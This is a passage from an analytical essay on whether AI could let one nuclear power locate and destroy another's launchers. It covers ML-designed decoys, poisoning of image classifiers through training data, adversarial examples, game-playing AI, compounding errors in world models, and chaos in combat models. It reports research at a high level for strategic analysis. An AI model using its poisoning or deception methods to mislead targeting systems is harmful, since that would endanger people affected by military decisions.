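AI can also help the side that is hiding. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, British deception planners, working informally, led the Germans to expect an invasion at Pas-de-Calais. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that machine learning could make such work systematic. They use the term "fog of war machines" for automated planners that design deceptions to confuse an enemy's sensors and analysts.

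In one method, a generator program produces fakes, a discriminator program tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves by learning from the other's results. This technique has produced convincing photographs of people who don't exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think engineers could adapt it to imitate the sensor readings of important military targets. It can also produce scenes that make no sense, such as an image that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. B might similarly combine decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment so that neither A's analysts nor its software could interpret the sensor data.

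B also has better data, because it can study all of its own forces while A sees only what its sensors pick up. Lin adds that B can test its countermeasures against simulated attacks, whereas A has to plan without knowing how B will respond. A needs genuine examples to recognise fakes, and B can limit how many there are. B can also add signs of forgery to its real radio messages so that A dismisses them. But B may not know what A's newest sensors can detect.

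### Poisoned data and misleading inputs

B can tamper with A's classifier during training, which is known as data poisoning. Suppose B spends two years fitting a large metal panel to every launcher A is likely to photograph. A's classifier may learn to look for the panel. If B's crews then remove the panels in a crisis, the classifier's miss rate could rise from 5 per cent of launchers to 40 per cent. A's tests would not have revealed this weakness, because the test pictures came from the same two years.

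The trick would benefit B's whole force at once, as would a shared error in missile accuracy. But B would have to keep it up for years without a human analyst or a spy noticing. A could protect itself by training the program on simulated launchers without panels, but only if someone had anticipated the trick.

B can also wait until the classifier is in use and show it an adversarial example, which is an input designed to make it fail. In a famous case, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that caused an image program to classify it as a rifle. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much an attacker needs to know in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a small network that classified 73 per cent of simple images correctly. An attacker who knew every detail of the network could cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. One who knew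 neither its design nor its training data could build a substitute network, alter images to fool it, and use them to cut the original's accuracy to 18 per cent. When they blurred the substitute's training images to imitate an attacker with different sensors, accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

In that experiment, the attacker could alter the digital images directly. B can't normally do this to pictures from A's satellites, so it would have to paint or cover the launcher itself. Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies. The attacks are difficult to design and use in the field, and simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further.

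The study's survey of other research ends in 2020, and its network was far simpler than current image systems, so its percentages don't show how well a military classifier would perform in 2026. Its point about recovery is more relevant here. Once A notices an attack on its classifier, it may need days or weeks to develop a fix, though it can then install the new software within hours. Noticing the attack can depend on luck or spot checks. A could learn from its mistakes in a long war, but in a first strike it might discover the mistake only when B's surviving missiles were on their way.

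### How a better seeker could see through it

A decoy has to fool every sensor A uses. Suppose A checks each object's shape, heat, radar echo and radio signals, and a decoy has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each check. Only about 56 of the 900 decoys would pass all four. But if a real launcher passes each check 95 per cent of the time, about 19 of the 100 launchers would fail at least one. A would do better to weigh the four results together than to require an object to pass all four, though it would still have to choose between attacking more decoys and missing more launchers.

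A much more capable AI might also find clues that B doesn't know it is leaving. For example, the crew of a launcher carrying a real missile might brake earlier on hills or park further from other vehicles. This is the most plausible way for a large lead in AI to defeat deception, because B can't remove a clue that it hasn't noticed. B could use its own AI to look for such clues first, but if B were far behind, its AI might not be good enough to find them. Some deceptions leave no clue, however. If B moves its launchers unseen between 1,000 identical closed shelters and leaves no difference that a sensor can detect, even the most intelligent observer can only guess which shelters are occupied.

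Recent studies of conventional war support both sides. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, finds that deception has become harder as precision weapons guided by military and commercial sensors have spread. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger et al., 2026), a preliminary assessment that Geist co-wrote, includes hiding versus finding among the four competitions and advises the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception. The finding and the advice are compatible, since an army under constant observation needs deception more, even if it is harder to achieve.

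Successful deception might not make either side feel safe. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) presents Geist's view as a reason to think nuclear deterrence could hold. Geist and Blumenthal, however, expected a more nervous world in which countries could no longer judge whether attack or defence had the advantage. B can't be sure its decoys will work, and A may attack because it wrongly believes it has seen through them. In a December interview on WWNO (2023), Geist called AI's potential for deception the key development to worry about. He thought an outsider would still find it difficult, at least for now, to trick the United States and Russia into a nuclear exchange, partly because of how the two countries confirm that an attack is under way.

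### What would show which side gains more

Lonergan calls for researchers to test claims about AI and deterrence. A useful trial would set a team that hides launchers against a team that looks for them, without telling the seekers how many launchers there were or what kinds of decoy to expect. The organisers could then give both teams better AI and run the trial again. If the seekers missed fewer launchers at the same cost to each side, that would be evidence that AI helps the seekers more than the hiders. Giving better AI to only one team would show how much a lead in AI matters. The organisers would also need to report the seekers' worst results, because an average could conceal the few cases in which most launchers escaped detection.

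A would need strong evidence that its classifier almost never misses a launcher before it could rely on it for a disarming strike. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding all 100 of B's launchers, A can have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each one. A would need about 30,000 independent tests without a miss to establish this with 95 per cent confidence. It can't run those tests on B's real launchers, because B won't reveal which vehicles are real. Tests on imitations would measure only how well A finds launchers hidden in the ways it expects.

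## Game-playing AI and learned world models

With a complete list of B's launchers, A would still have to work out when to attack, in what order, and what to do if B reacted early. The hope that AI could do this comes largely from its record in games, where programs have found plans that strong human players had never considered. Those programs depend on conditions that games provide but a nuclear crisis may not.

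### Looking ahead in chess and Go

The oldest method is lookahead search. The journalist Timothy Lee describes a simple version in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023). When Lee was a student, he and his team wrote a chess program that listed every four-move sequence and scored the resulting positions by adding up the values of the pieces, with nine points for a queen and five for a rook. It then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. The program checkmated Lee's professor. Game theorists use the same method to solve the small game between A and B.

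The number of sequences the method must examine grows quickly. A chess position offers about 35 moves on average, so there are about 1.5 million four-move sequences and about 2,800 trillion ten-move sequences. Stronger programs examine only the promising sequences, and they need a good way to judge a position without playing to the end of the game.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to do both through self-play, starting with only the rules. A neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search used these to look further ahead and choose better moves. The results of the games then trained the network, which improved the next search. After nine hours of training it could beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. The same method worked in Go. AlphaZero used the rules of each game as an exact world model.

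DeepMind's later program MuZero looked ahead using a model it had learned, instead of the rules of the game. The model predicted where a series of moves would lead and who was likely to win. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences, points out that MuZero could use its model repeatedly in a long search without the predictions going wrong. But MuZero learned the model by playing a vast number of games under the real rules, and A has no real nuclear wars to learn from.

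### Bluffing and hidden pieces

The value of a chess move depends only on the position, but the value of a poker move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets another 100, with either the best hand or a worthless one. Her opponent must put in 100 for a chance to win 200, so he breaks even by calling if one such bet in three is a bluff. He should always fold if she bluffs less often than that, and always call if she bluffs more often. A bluff therefore has no fixed value that a program could look up.

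A has the same problem when it searches for launchers. If it usually searches the forests, B's crews will prefer to hide in the towns. A can't work out where to look without considering how its own habits affect B's choices.

Programs had beaten top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em by 2018. Two players' hands can be combined in only about 1.6 million ways, few enough for a computer to store. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, studied Fog of War chess, which has too many possibilities for that approach. Players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and a million or more positions may look the same to a player. A program that also tried to cover everything each player might think about the other's knowledge could have to consider a billion billion positions.

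The program, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen. On each turn it picks a few hundred of them at random and calculates an approximate equilibrium, ignoring the deeper levels of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks. Running on an ordinary computer, it beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. Extra thinking time helped less and less. A version with an eighth of a second per move scored 56.4 per cent against one with half that time, but a version with 16 seconds scored only 52.3 per cent against one with 8.

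Obscuro would not transfer directly to a much larger problem. It borrows its judgement of positions from Stockfish, which works because the game resembles ordinary chess, and it has to store every possible position. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, introduced a program for it called Ataraxos, which has three main parts:

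- One network learns from self-play to choose moves and predict who will win.
- A second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved.
- During a game, a search generates likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, tries out moves against each, and adjusts the first network's choice.

The Stratego AI Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer could study its play between games, but it could not adapt to his. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier projects had spent millions without reaching this level.

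In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report similar success with a fast-moving war game in which much of the map is hidden. They trained their program for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These programs show that AI can plan well against an opponent whose pieces it can't see. But none of them wins every time. Obscuro lost a fifth of its games against the top human, and Straka and colleagues' program lost about a quarter in the longer match. Better play can't remove every loss, because hidden information leaves some of the result to luck. Zhang and Sandholm note that even a perfect player would occasionally lose to an opponent who moved at random. Winning 80 per cent of games against the best human is a very good result, but the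 leader in the earlier example needed a 99 per cent chance of success before an unprovoked strike made sense.

### Opponents who are not copies

Poker, Stratego and chess are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so a program can learn one by playing against itself without studying people. In a nuclear crisis both sides can lose, so an equilibrium strategy no longer has this guarantee. For example, a driving program trained only among copies of itself might learn to drive on the left, which works among the copies but would fail in France, where people drive on the right.

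In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make promises they may break, and then reveal their orders at the same moment. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that combined a language model with a planner and finished in the top tenth of players in an online league. Meta trained it through self-play and on records of tens of thousands of games between people, so that it could learn how people negotiate. There are no such records of leaders deciding how to respond to a nuclear attack. Diplomacy also differs from nuclear strategy in that its rules are fixed and all players can see every army and fleet.

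### What the games supply

Sokota and colleagues conclude that their methods make practical AI achievable for many problems where people can build "fast, accurate simulators". The table compares what Ataraxos had with what A would have.

| What the program needs | In Stratego | In a nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The rulebook covers every legal move | B may have weapons, orders or fallbacks that A has never heard of |
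| A fast, exact simulator | A computer can play millions of moves a second | A can simulate a missile's flight well, but not B's leaders and crews |
| A clear score | Capturing the flag wins the game | Someone has to choose the payoffs |
| Repetition | The program can practise as often as its designers like | No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war |
| The truth about what was hidden | Practice games record every piece | B keeps its deployments and orders secret |

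Ataraxos learned to guess hidden pieces because its practice games contained the right answers. A could train a similar network to guess where B's launchers are, but A would need many past cases in which it later found out where the launchers had been.

A could get around all five problems by writing its own war simulator and having a program play it millions of times. The program might become unbeatable in the simulator, but whether it would win a real war depends on how closely the simulator resembles one.

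### Learning the rules from examples

If nobody can write down the rules, a machine might learn a world model from examples of situations, actions and what followed. In an influential design from 2018, one network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, a second predicted how an action would change those numbers, and a small controller learned to choose actions in the environment simulated by those predictions. Wang and colleagues describe two newer approaches. Some models generate the next frames of a video, while others predict only abstract features of the scene, so they don't have to reproduce details such as every leaf on a tree.

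All of these models need a lot of data. GameNGen, a model that imitates the shooting game Doom, learned from 900 million frames recorded while another program played the real game. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then a small amount of data from robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the model could plan movements for robot arms in two laboratories not in its robot training data.

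*RoboJEPA* (2026) describes how a robot plans with such a model. The robot has a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf. The planner proposes many sequences of movements, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and scores each one by how close its predicted result is to the goal. The robot makes only the first movement of the best sequence, then looks again and replans, so a mistaken prediction does little harm.

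A could plan like this during a long crisis, when it can move a ship, watch B's response and reconsider. But it can't call its missiles back after launching them, so most of the predictions behind a first strike have to be right before the strike starts.

World models are improving quickly. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that generates worlds a user can explore in real time, with sound and more advanced physics. But a scene can look convincing and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues report a test of nine models in which researchers changed one feature of a scene and checked whether the predicted video changed correctly. No model scored above 52 per cent. The average score was about 40 per cent for changes to an object's colour or size, and 14 per cent for changes to its mass, which a viewer can't see.

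The survey also found that only 6 of 163 systems let a user ask for facts such as the position or mass of an object. A military planner would need to know how many launchers had survived, and a realistic film of the aftermath would not provide that number. These tests concern everyday physical scenes and are weak evidence of how well AI might predict a government's decisions, for which there are far fewer examples.

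### How small errors add up

To look several steps ahead, a planner feeds the model's predictions back into the model. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that every step is right is about 90 per cent over ten steps but only about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) over 100.

People's decisions are harder to predict than the movement of a robot arm. If A could predict each of B's decisions with probability 0.9, it would have less than an even chance of getting seven in a row right. This is a problem for OpenAI's idea that a side with a longer planning horizon could set traps many decisions ahead.

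A doesn't always have to predict what B will do, though. It could look for a plan that works whatever B does, much as a chess program prepares for every good reply. Errors in predicting B's choice would then matter less, but A would still need a complete list of B's options and a correct prediction of what would follow from each.

The calculation also treats every error as equally serious and permanent. Some errors don't matter, such as placing a lorry a few metres too far north, while others change everything that follows. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes how small deviations can push an imagined sequence into situations that could not arise in reality.

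In experiments, learned world models differ widely in how quickly their predictions get worse. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models in simple environments. One was accurate over short periods, but its error then grew exponentially, while the others got worse much more slowly. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. In the tests in *PAN* (2025), every model became less consistent as its predictions got longer, some much faster than others, and models that made good single predictions did not necessarily make good long ones.

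A small study suggests that short tests can even be misleading. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of a model that steers a dot between two rooms. The least accurate version's one-step prediction error was seven times that of the most accurate. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions planned better. For goals four times further ahead, the least accurate version planned best, and the other two finished further from the goal than random movement did. This was one researcher working with a toy environment and a single training run for each version, so the result may not hold elsewhere. If it does, A could not judge a model's forecast of a whole war from its success at predicting tomorrow's patrols.

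Training methods can reduce the problem. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a baseline model's predictions had broken down by step 100 in all three of the long robot tasks shown, while a model trained by a new method stayed much closer to what really happened. Within the range tested, robots also learned more from longer imagined sequences. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies help but none eliminates the problem. One remedy is to return regularly to real observations, which a robot can do more easily than a government whose missiles are already in flight. Wang and colleagues found no study that proved a limit on how fast these errors could grow in the worst case.

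### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Errors also matter when a planner compares many plans. Suppose A's simulator scores 1,000 plans, each with a true 60 per cent chance of success. The scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 52 and 68 per cent. A chooses the plan with the highest score. On average, the largest of 1,000 such errors is about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen plan appears to have an 86 per cent chance of success.

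| Plans compared | Average score of the best-looking plan | Its real chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 72% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 60% |

With a million plans, A's computer would report that the odds had reached the 99 per cent threshold for an unprovoked attack, although the real odds had not improved. A faster computer would overstate the odds even more.

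Searching does help if some plans really are better than others. Suppose the plans' real chances of success also vary around 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best-looking of 1,000 plans would then score about 89 per cent on average, but its real chance of success would be about 66 per cent. A would have found a better-than-average plan, but about four fifths of the apparent improvement would be error.

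An analyst who knew the size of the errors could reduce the score accordingly. A could also test the winning plan on a second simulator. If its errors were independent of the first's, the plans in the table would average 60 per cent on it and A would discover the mistake. But two simulators built from the same intelligence about B would probably share many errors.

A simulator's errors are also often systematic. If its programmers forgot that B's crews can fire without an order from the capital, it will overrate every plan that relies on cutting communications, and a thorough search will favour those plans. Researchers call this model exploitation, and the survey *World Models* (2026) lists it among the risks of planning at several levels of detail. It makes a strange new plan hard to judge, because the plan might be a good idea that no general had thought of, or it might work only because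 of a mistake in the program. Unlike a chess move, the plan can't safely be tested by trying it.

### King and Lee on simulating the world

Lee and one of his readers, Isaac King, discussed much of this in public. In his 2023 essay, Lee argued that chess had misled people about AI, because better algorithms and more computing power always make a chess program stronger, while most important tasks also require knowledge that computing alone can't supply. His example was military planners, who work with incomplete and inaccurate information and find out in battle that some of their assumptions were wrong.

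King replied in a comment on Understanding AI that the real world also follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics. The real world allows vastly more moves than chess, he wrote, but chess already has far too many to search completely, and programs succeeded by learning which ones to ignore. He thought that planning with hidden information was much like planning in chess, except that the planner assigns probabilities to the opponent's moves. He described geopolitics as "the same kind of thing as board games, just a more complicated instance".

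He also quoted a professional player of the video game StarCraft, who said that DeepMind's AlphaStar played so unusually that it made him wonder how much of the game people had explored. A later comment in the thread explains that a neural network would learn shortcuts from the results of many experiments, as AlphaZero did in chess, rather than simulate a person particle by particle, which would be impossible.

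King is right that the number of possible moves doesn't separate games from reality, but the bluffing example shows that hidden information does more than add probabilities to chess. This mistake no longer helps Lee much, because Obscuro and Ataraxos have dealt with hidden information in large games. King's appeal to physics is the weaker part of his case, because the laws of motion describe how a submarine moves from a known position, and A doesn't know the position.

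Lee answered in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, where he accepted that simulation works for some physical tasks. OpenAI had trained a robot hand in simulation that could then solve a real Rubik's Cube. His main example was Waymo, the self-driving car company, which said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Its cars crashed much less often than human drivers but still had trouble with situations such as a police officer directing traffic. Lee argued that simulating the officer accurately would require simulating his brain as well as his body.

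He then imagined Xi Jinping asking an AI for the best way to invade Taiwan. The AI would need to know where Taiwan's troops were, whether its allies had secret weapons, how soldiers on both sides felt and whether the American public would support a war, none of which it could deduce from first principles. Waymo can compare its simulator with millions of miles of real driving, but China can't carry out "practice invasions". Lee wrote that a program that wins in a simulated world, unlike one that wins at chess, has solved a different and probably easier problem than the real one.

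The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Waymo's cars have now driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver. Waymo's new world model, based on an earlier version of Genie, can generate events the cars have never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This partly supports King, because the model applies what it learned from other people's videos to driving. But Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement, and it also had about ten times as many real miles as in 2021, so its progress doesn't show that simulation can replace experience.

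Nuclear war is a harder case than Taiwan, because planners of an invasion can study earlier landings and recent wars. The only nuclear attacks were the two on Japan in 1945, and Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Researchers can study weapons tests, military exercises, false alarms and past crises, but none of these includes a government deciding what to do after losing most of its nuclear forces. They could also generate as much text as they wanted by asking language models to act out imaginary wars. But when a reader asked about artificial training data, Lee replied that in most fields it can only summarise existing knowledge, and that new knowledge has to come from contact with the outside world.

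### How good the simulator has to be

One reply to Lee is that a simulator doesn't have to be exact to be useful. He says so about the robot hand, and rough judgements can work well in games. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation in Obscuro with a crude count of pieces and visible squares, the program still scored 55 per cent against the previous best AI. In a conventional war, where A can correct its mistakes as it goes, even a simulator that was often wrong could give A a real advantage.

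The reply is much weaker for a disarming strike. A simulator accurate to within five percentage points can distinguish a 60 per cent chance of success from a 90 per cent chance, but not 94 per cent from 99. With the payoffs used earlier, A should wait if the chance is 94 per cent and attack if it is just above 99.

A cleverer planner might not need precision. When Lee asked the philosopher Nick Bostrom how an AI could invent new technology without years of trial and error, Bostrom suggested that it could choose designs that would work even if some measurements were wrong. Similarly, A might wait for a day when all of B's submarines were in port, and then it wouldn't need a model of how sound travels through the ocean. This is the best version of the argument because A has to know less. B can defeat that particular plan by always keeping one submarine at sea.

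Another reply is to build uncertainty into the planning. Engineers can train many models on the same data and test each plan in all of them. Differences between the models' predictions show where those predictions are unreliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models this way, because the sets of about five used in earlier work estimated the uncertainty in long predictions poorly.

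Suppose a plan has a 99 per cent chance of success in 90 of A's 100 models and a 30 per cent chance in the other 10. Its average chance of success is about 92 per cent, so A should not attack. This method would protect A from many overrated plans, and an AI that used it properly would probably advise against a first strike in most cases. The method offers less protection against something that all 100 models leave out. Similarly, Lee notes that rocket engineers who don't realise that fuel will slosh around in the tank will leave the sloshing out of their simulator.

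The most practical reply is that A can measure parts of the problem in peacetime by testing its own missiles, mapping B's silos, recording B's submarines and timing B's launchers during exercises. A commenter on Lee's first essay pointed out that engineers design skyscrapers using detailed models and past data rather than trial and error, and even a completely new design usually stands up the first time.

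The comparison with structural engineering largely holds for the physical parts of a strike, such as missile accuracy and flight times. But engineers can learn from thousands of earlier buildings and make beams stronger than necessary. The wind also doesn't change in response to their plans, whereas B can change its patrols, codes and standing orders whenever it suspects that A has learned them.

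A also can't test a whole strike, so it would have to estimate the outcome by multiplying the results for each part and assuming that it has left nothing out. For some parts, including whether the surviving crews would fire, it would have no wartime measurements.

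## Chaos, missing variables and human decisions in war

People who doubt that AI could plan a disarming strike often say that war is chaotic. They use the word for at least five different problems, and better data or faster computers help with some much more than others.

| Problem | Example | What more data can do | What more computing can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to initial conditions: small differences at the start grow into large ones | Next month's weather over B's bases | Extend the forecast a little | Help until errors in the data dominate |
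| True randomness | The moment at which a radioactive atom decays | Improve the odds, but not reveal the outcome | Calculate the odds |
| Unmeasured facts | The position of B's submarine | Solve the problem | Help if the data already contain clues |
| Variables missing from the model | Fire, in a model that counts only blast | Help if someone thinks to look | Give a more precise wrong answer |
| An opponent who chooses to be unpredictable | A launcher crew that tosses a coin to pick a road | Help only after the toss | Work out the odds, but not the choice |

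Mathematicians use "chaos" only for sensitivity to initial conditions. It can occur even when exact rules determine everything that happens.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In a chaotic system, an initial error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the growth rate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

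t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every day, so λ is about 0.69 per day, and A can tolerate an error 100 times as large as the one in its current data.

| Accuracy of the data | How long the forecast lasts |
|---|---|
| Present | 6.6 days |
| 10 times better | 10 days |
| 1,000 times better | 16.6 days |
| 1,000,000 times better | 26.6 days |

Data a thousand times more accurate would extend a forecast by only about ten days, because the error doubles about once a day and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this result to argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a machine with unlimited computing power could not predict everything. They wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop.

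*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction among three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the expected point, it meets the curved edge at a different angle and leaves in a different direction. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error is at least five times as large. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum physics rules out aiming the ball much more precisely than to within an atom's width, and even a thousandfold improvement would let us predict only about four more bounces.

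The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. In meteorologist Edward Lorenz's simple 1963 weather model, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as she likes if she makes the initial error small enough. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes his later proposal that in flows with many scales of motion, better data cannot extend the forecast beyond a fixed limit. Roughly, small swirls change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster too. If the first improvement in the data added two days to the forecast, and each later improvement added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed four days.

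AI weather models now match or beat conventional ones on many measures for forecasts of up to about two weeks, but they have not clearly overcome Lorenz's limit. Selz and Craig found that AI models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow into large ones, according to Eos' *AI meets its match*. In the model they tested, disturbances grew much too slowly, which wrongly implied that forecasts could reach indefinitely far ahead. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from Google DeepMind's GraphCast by adjusting its starting conditions. But they needed to know the later weather to find the right adjustments. The same adjustments helped a different AI model much less, which suggests that they partly corrected GraphCast's own errors.

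A war simulator that learned from data could share the fault Selz and Craig found. It might smooth away the small events that decide real battles and give the same answer every time. A's planners might mistake this consistency for accuracy.

Machine learning does better on simpler systems. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 small chaotic systems, and the best made accurate predictions for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. An error grows about 2.7 times in one Lyapunov time (1/λ), so it grows about 26 billion times in 24. Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?* calls claims of accurate forecasts beyond even one Lyapunov time dubious. Gilpin's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for small systems with nearly perfect data, but A will never have such data about B's submarines.

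Chaos of this kind matters less for a first strike than critics suggest. If errors double daily, they grow by only about 1.5 per cent during a missile's half-hour flight. A can forecast the wind over B's silos for that long, and small errors in a missile's path don't multiply as they do in a pinball's. Chaos is a bigger problem for plans that depend on weeks of moves and replies, including the hypothetical traps in OpenAI's paper. Combat may also magnify small differences much faster than the weather does.

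### A simple battle with erratic results

*Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) reports chaos in a RAND battle model that has no randomness and very little detail. *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models* (Vinyard, 2001) lists the model's rules. At each step, the Blue army loses one soldier for every 2,048 in the Red army, and Red loses one for every 512 in Blue, so a Blue soldier is four times as effective as a Red one. The commanders follow fixed rules.

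| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for reinforcements | When Red has at least 4 times as many soldiers, or Blue has lost over 20% of its initial force | When Red has at most 2.5 times as many soldiers, or Red has lost over 20% of its initial force |
| Withdraws | When Red has at least 10 times as many soldiers, or Blue has lost over 30% | When Red has at most 1.5 times as many soldiers, or Red has lost over 30% |
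| Reinforcements available | Five groups of 300, each arriving after 70 steps | The same |

The study varied the initial size of both armies, in steps of ten soldiers, over nearly 70,000 battles. When Blue starts with 450 soldiers and Red's force rises from 700 to 1,800, the winner changes back and forth many times, so adding soldiers to Red's army can turn a victory into a defeat. When Blue starts with 900, Red never does worse by starting with more soldiers, as one would expect. This property is called monotonicity. Red loses until it has about 2,800 soldiers and wins with any larger force.

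Dewar and colleagues traced this to reinforcement decisions that depend on the state of the battle. Ten extra soldiers can delay a commander's call for reinforcements. The reinforcements then arrive later, which changes the balance of forces and the timing of the next call, and the two battles soon become very different.

Few analysts expect a combat model to predict a war exactly, but many use one to decide which of two forces is better. According to the journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), even this comparison requires monotonic results. Vinyard varied nine pairs of the model's 18 settings and found erratic regions in 78 of 144 maps of the results. In one test, rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic affected the outcome. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) reports chaos in another model and examines the sudden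 changes that occur when the defender withdraws.

None of this proves that real battles are chaotic, as the RAND team said. A critic named Cooper eliminated the erratic results in the case he examined by letting commanders count their reserves before deciding to withdraw, as a real commander would. Some of the chaos may therefore come from crude rules. Still, Vinyard reports that analysts later found similar behaviour in a large US Army model, after checking that its code and data were correct.

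Another remedy is to add randomness. Vinyard let the loss rates vary slightly and fought each battle 1,000 times, so that the map showed Red's chance of winning instead of a single winner. Making the loss rates random reduced the erratic behaviour about 10,000-fold on average, but some other choices made it up to 100 times worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, had warned that the results depend on where an analyst adds randomness and how much.

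So a planner can sometimes estimate the odds in a chaotic model even though nobody can predict a particular battle, and A needs only the probability that its strike will work. But a planner is unlikely to find a 99 per cent chance of success in a region of the model where small changes reverse the outcome. If a plan succeeds with 1,000 warheads and fails with 990 or 1,010, its success is probably an accident of the model.

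### Clausewitz and the people who fight

In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, Beyerchen (1992) argues that the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz understood war in much this way in the early 19th century. In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes, and an analyst can study the parts separately and add up the results. War is nonlinear because the two sides keep reacting to each other. Clausewitz compared them to wrestlers, who get into positions that neither could hold alone. An opponent may also try to change the rules, which is why Beyerchen writes that "war is not chess".

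Clausewitz called another source of unpredictability "friction". An army is made up of individuals, and even the least important of them may delay something or make it go wrong. Beyerchen cites the proverb about a kingdom lost for want of a horseshoe nail, and adds that nobody can calculate in advance which nail will matter.

Clausewitz also described an abstract "pure" war, a sudden and isolated act consisting of one decisive blow or several simultaneous ones, with a final result. He thought no actual war could be like this, so commanders would always have to work with probabilities. A disarming first strike is an attempt to fight such a war. If it worked, B would have no time to react, and most of the interaction Beyerchen describes would never happen. Beyerchen's argument therefore applies more strongly to the crisis before the strike and to whatever follows it than to the strike itself.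 But friction would still be a problem, because thousands of A's own people would have to do the right thing at the right moment, most of them for the first time.

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, is often credited with calming the captain, though accounts differ about what was said and how close the captain came to firing. With better intelligence, the Americans might have known about the torpedo, and perhaps about Arkhipov, but they would have been much less likely to have known what the captain would do after days of heat and bad air.

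AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. Neurons can behave chaotically, with errors growing in less than a second, so even a nearly perfect copy of a brain might soon act differently from the original. But AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) also says that people are often predictable. A well-drilled missile crew, for example, might carry out an order the same way every time. Nobody has shown that chaos in single neurons decides whether a leader orders retaliation.

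### Fire and smoke

Beyerchen borrows an account of chance from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Events can seem random because many small causes combine, because one tiny cause has grown into a large effect, or because people have studied parts of the world separately when those parts affect each other. Nuclear planners have overlooked this kind of interaction at least twice.

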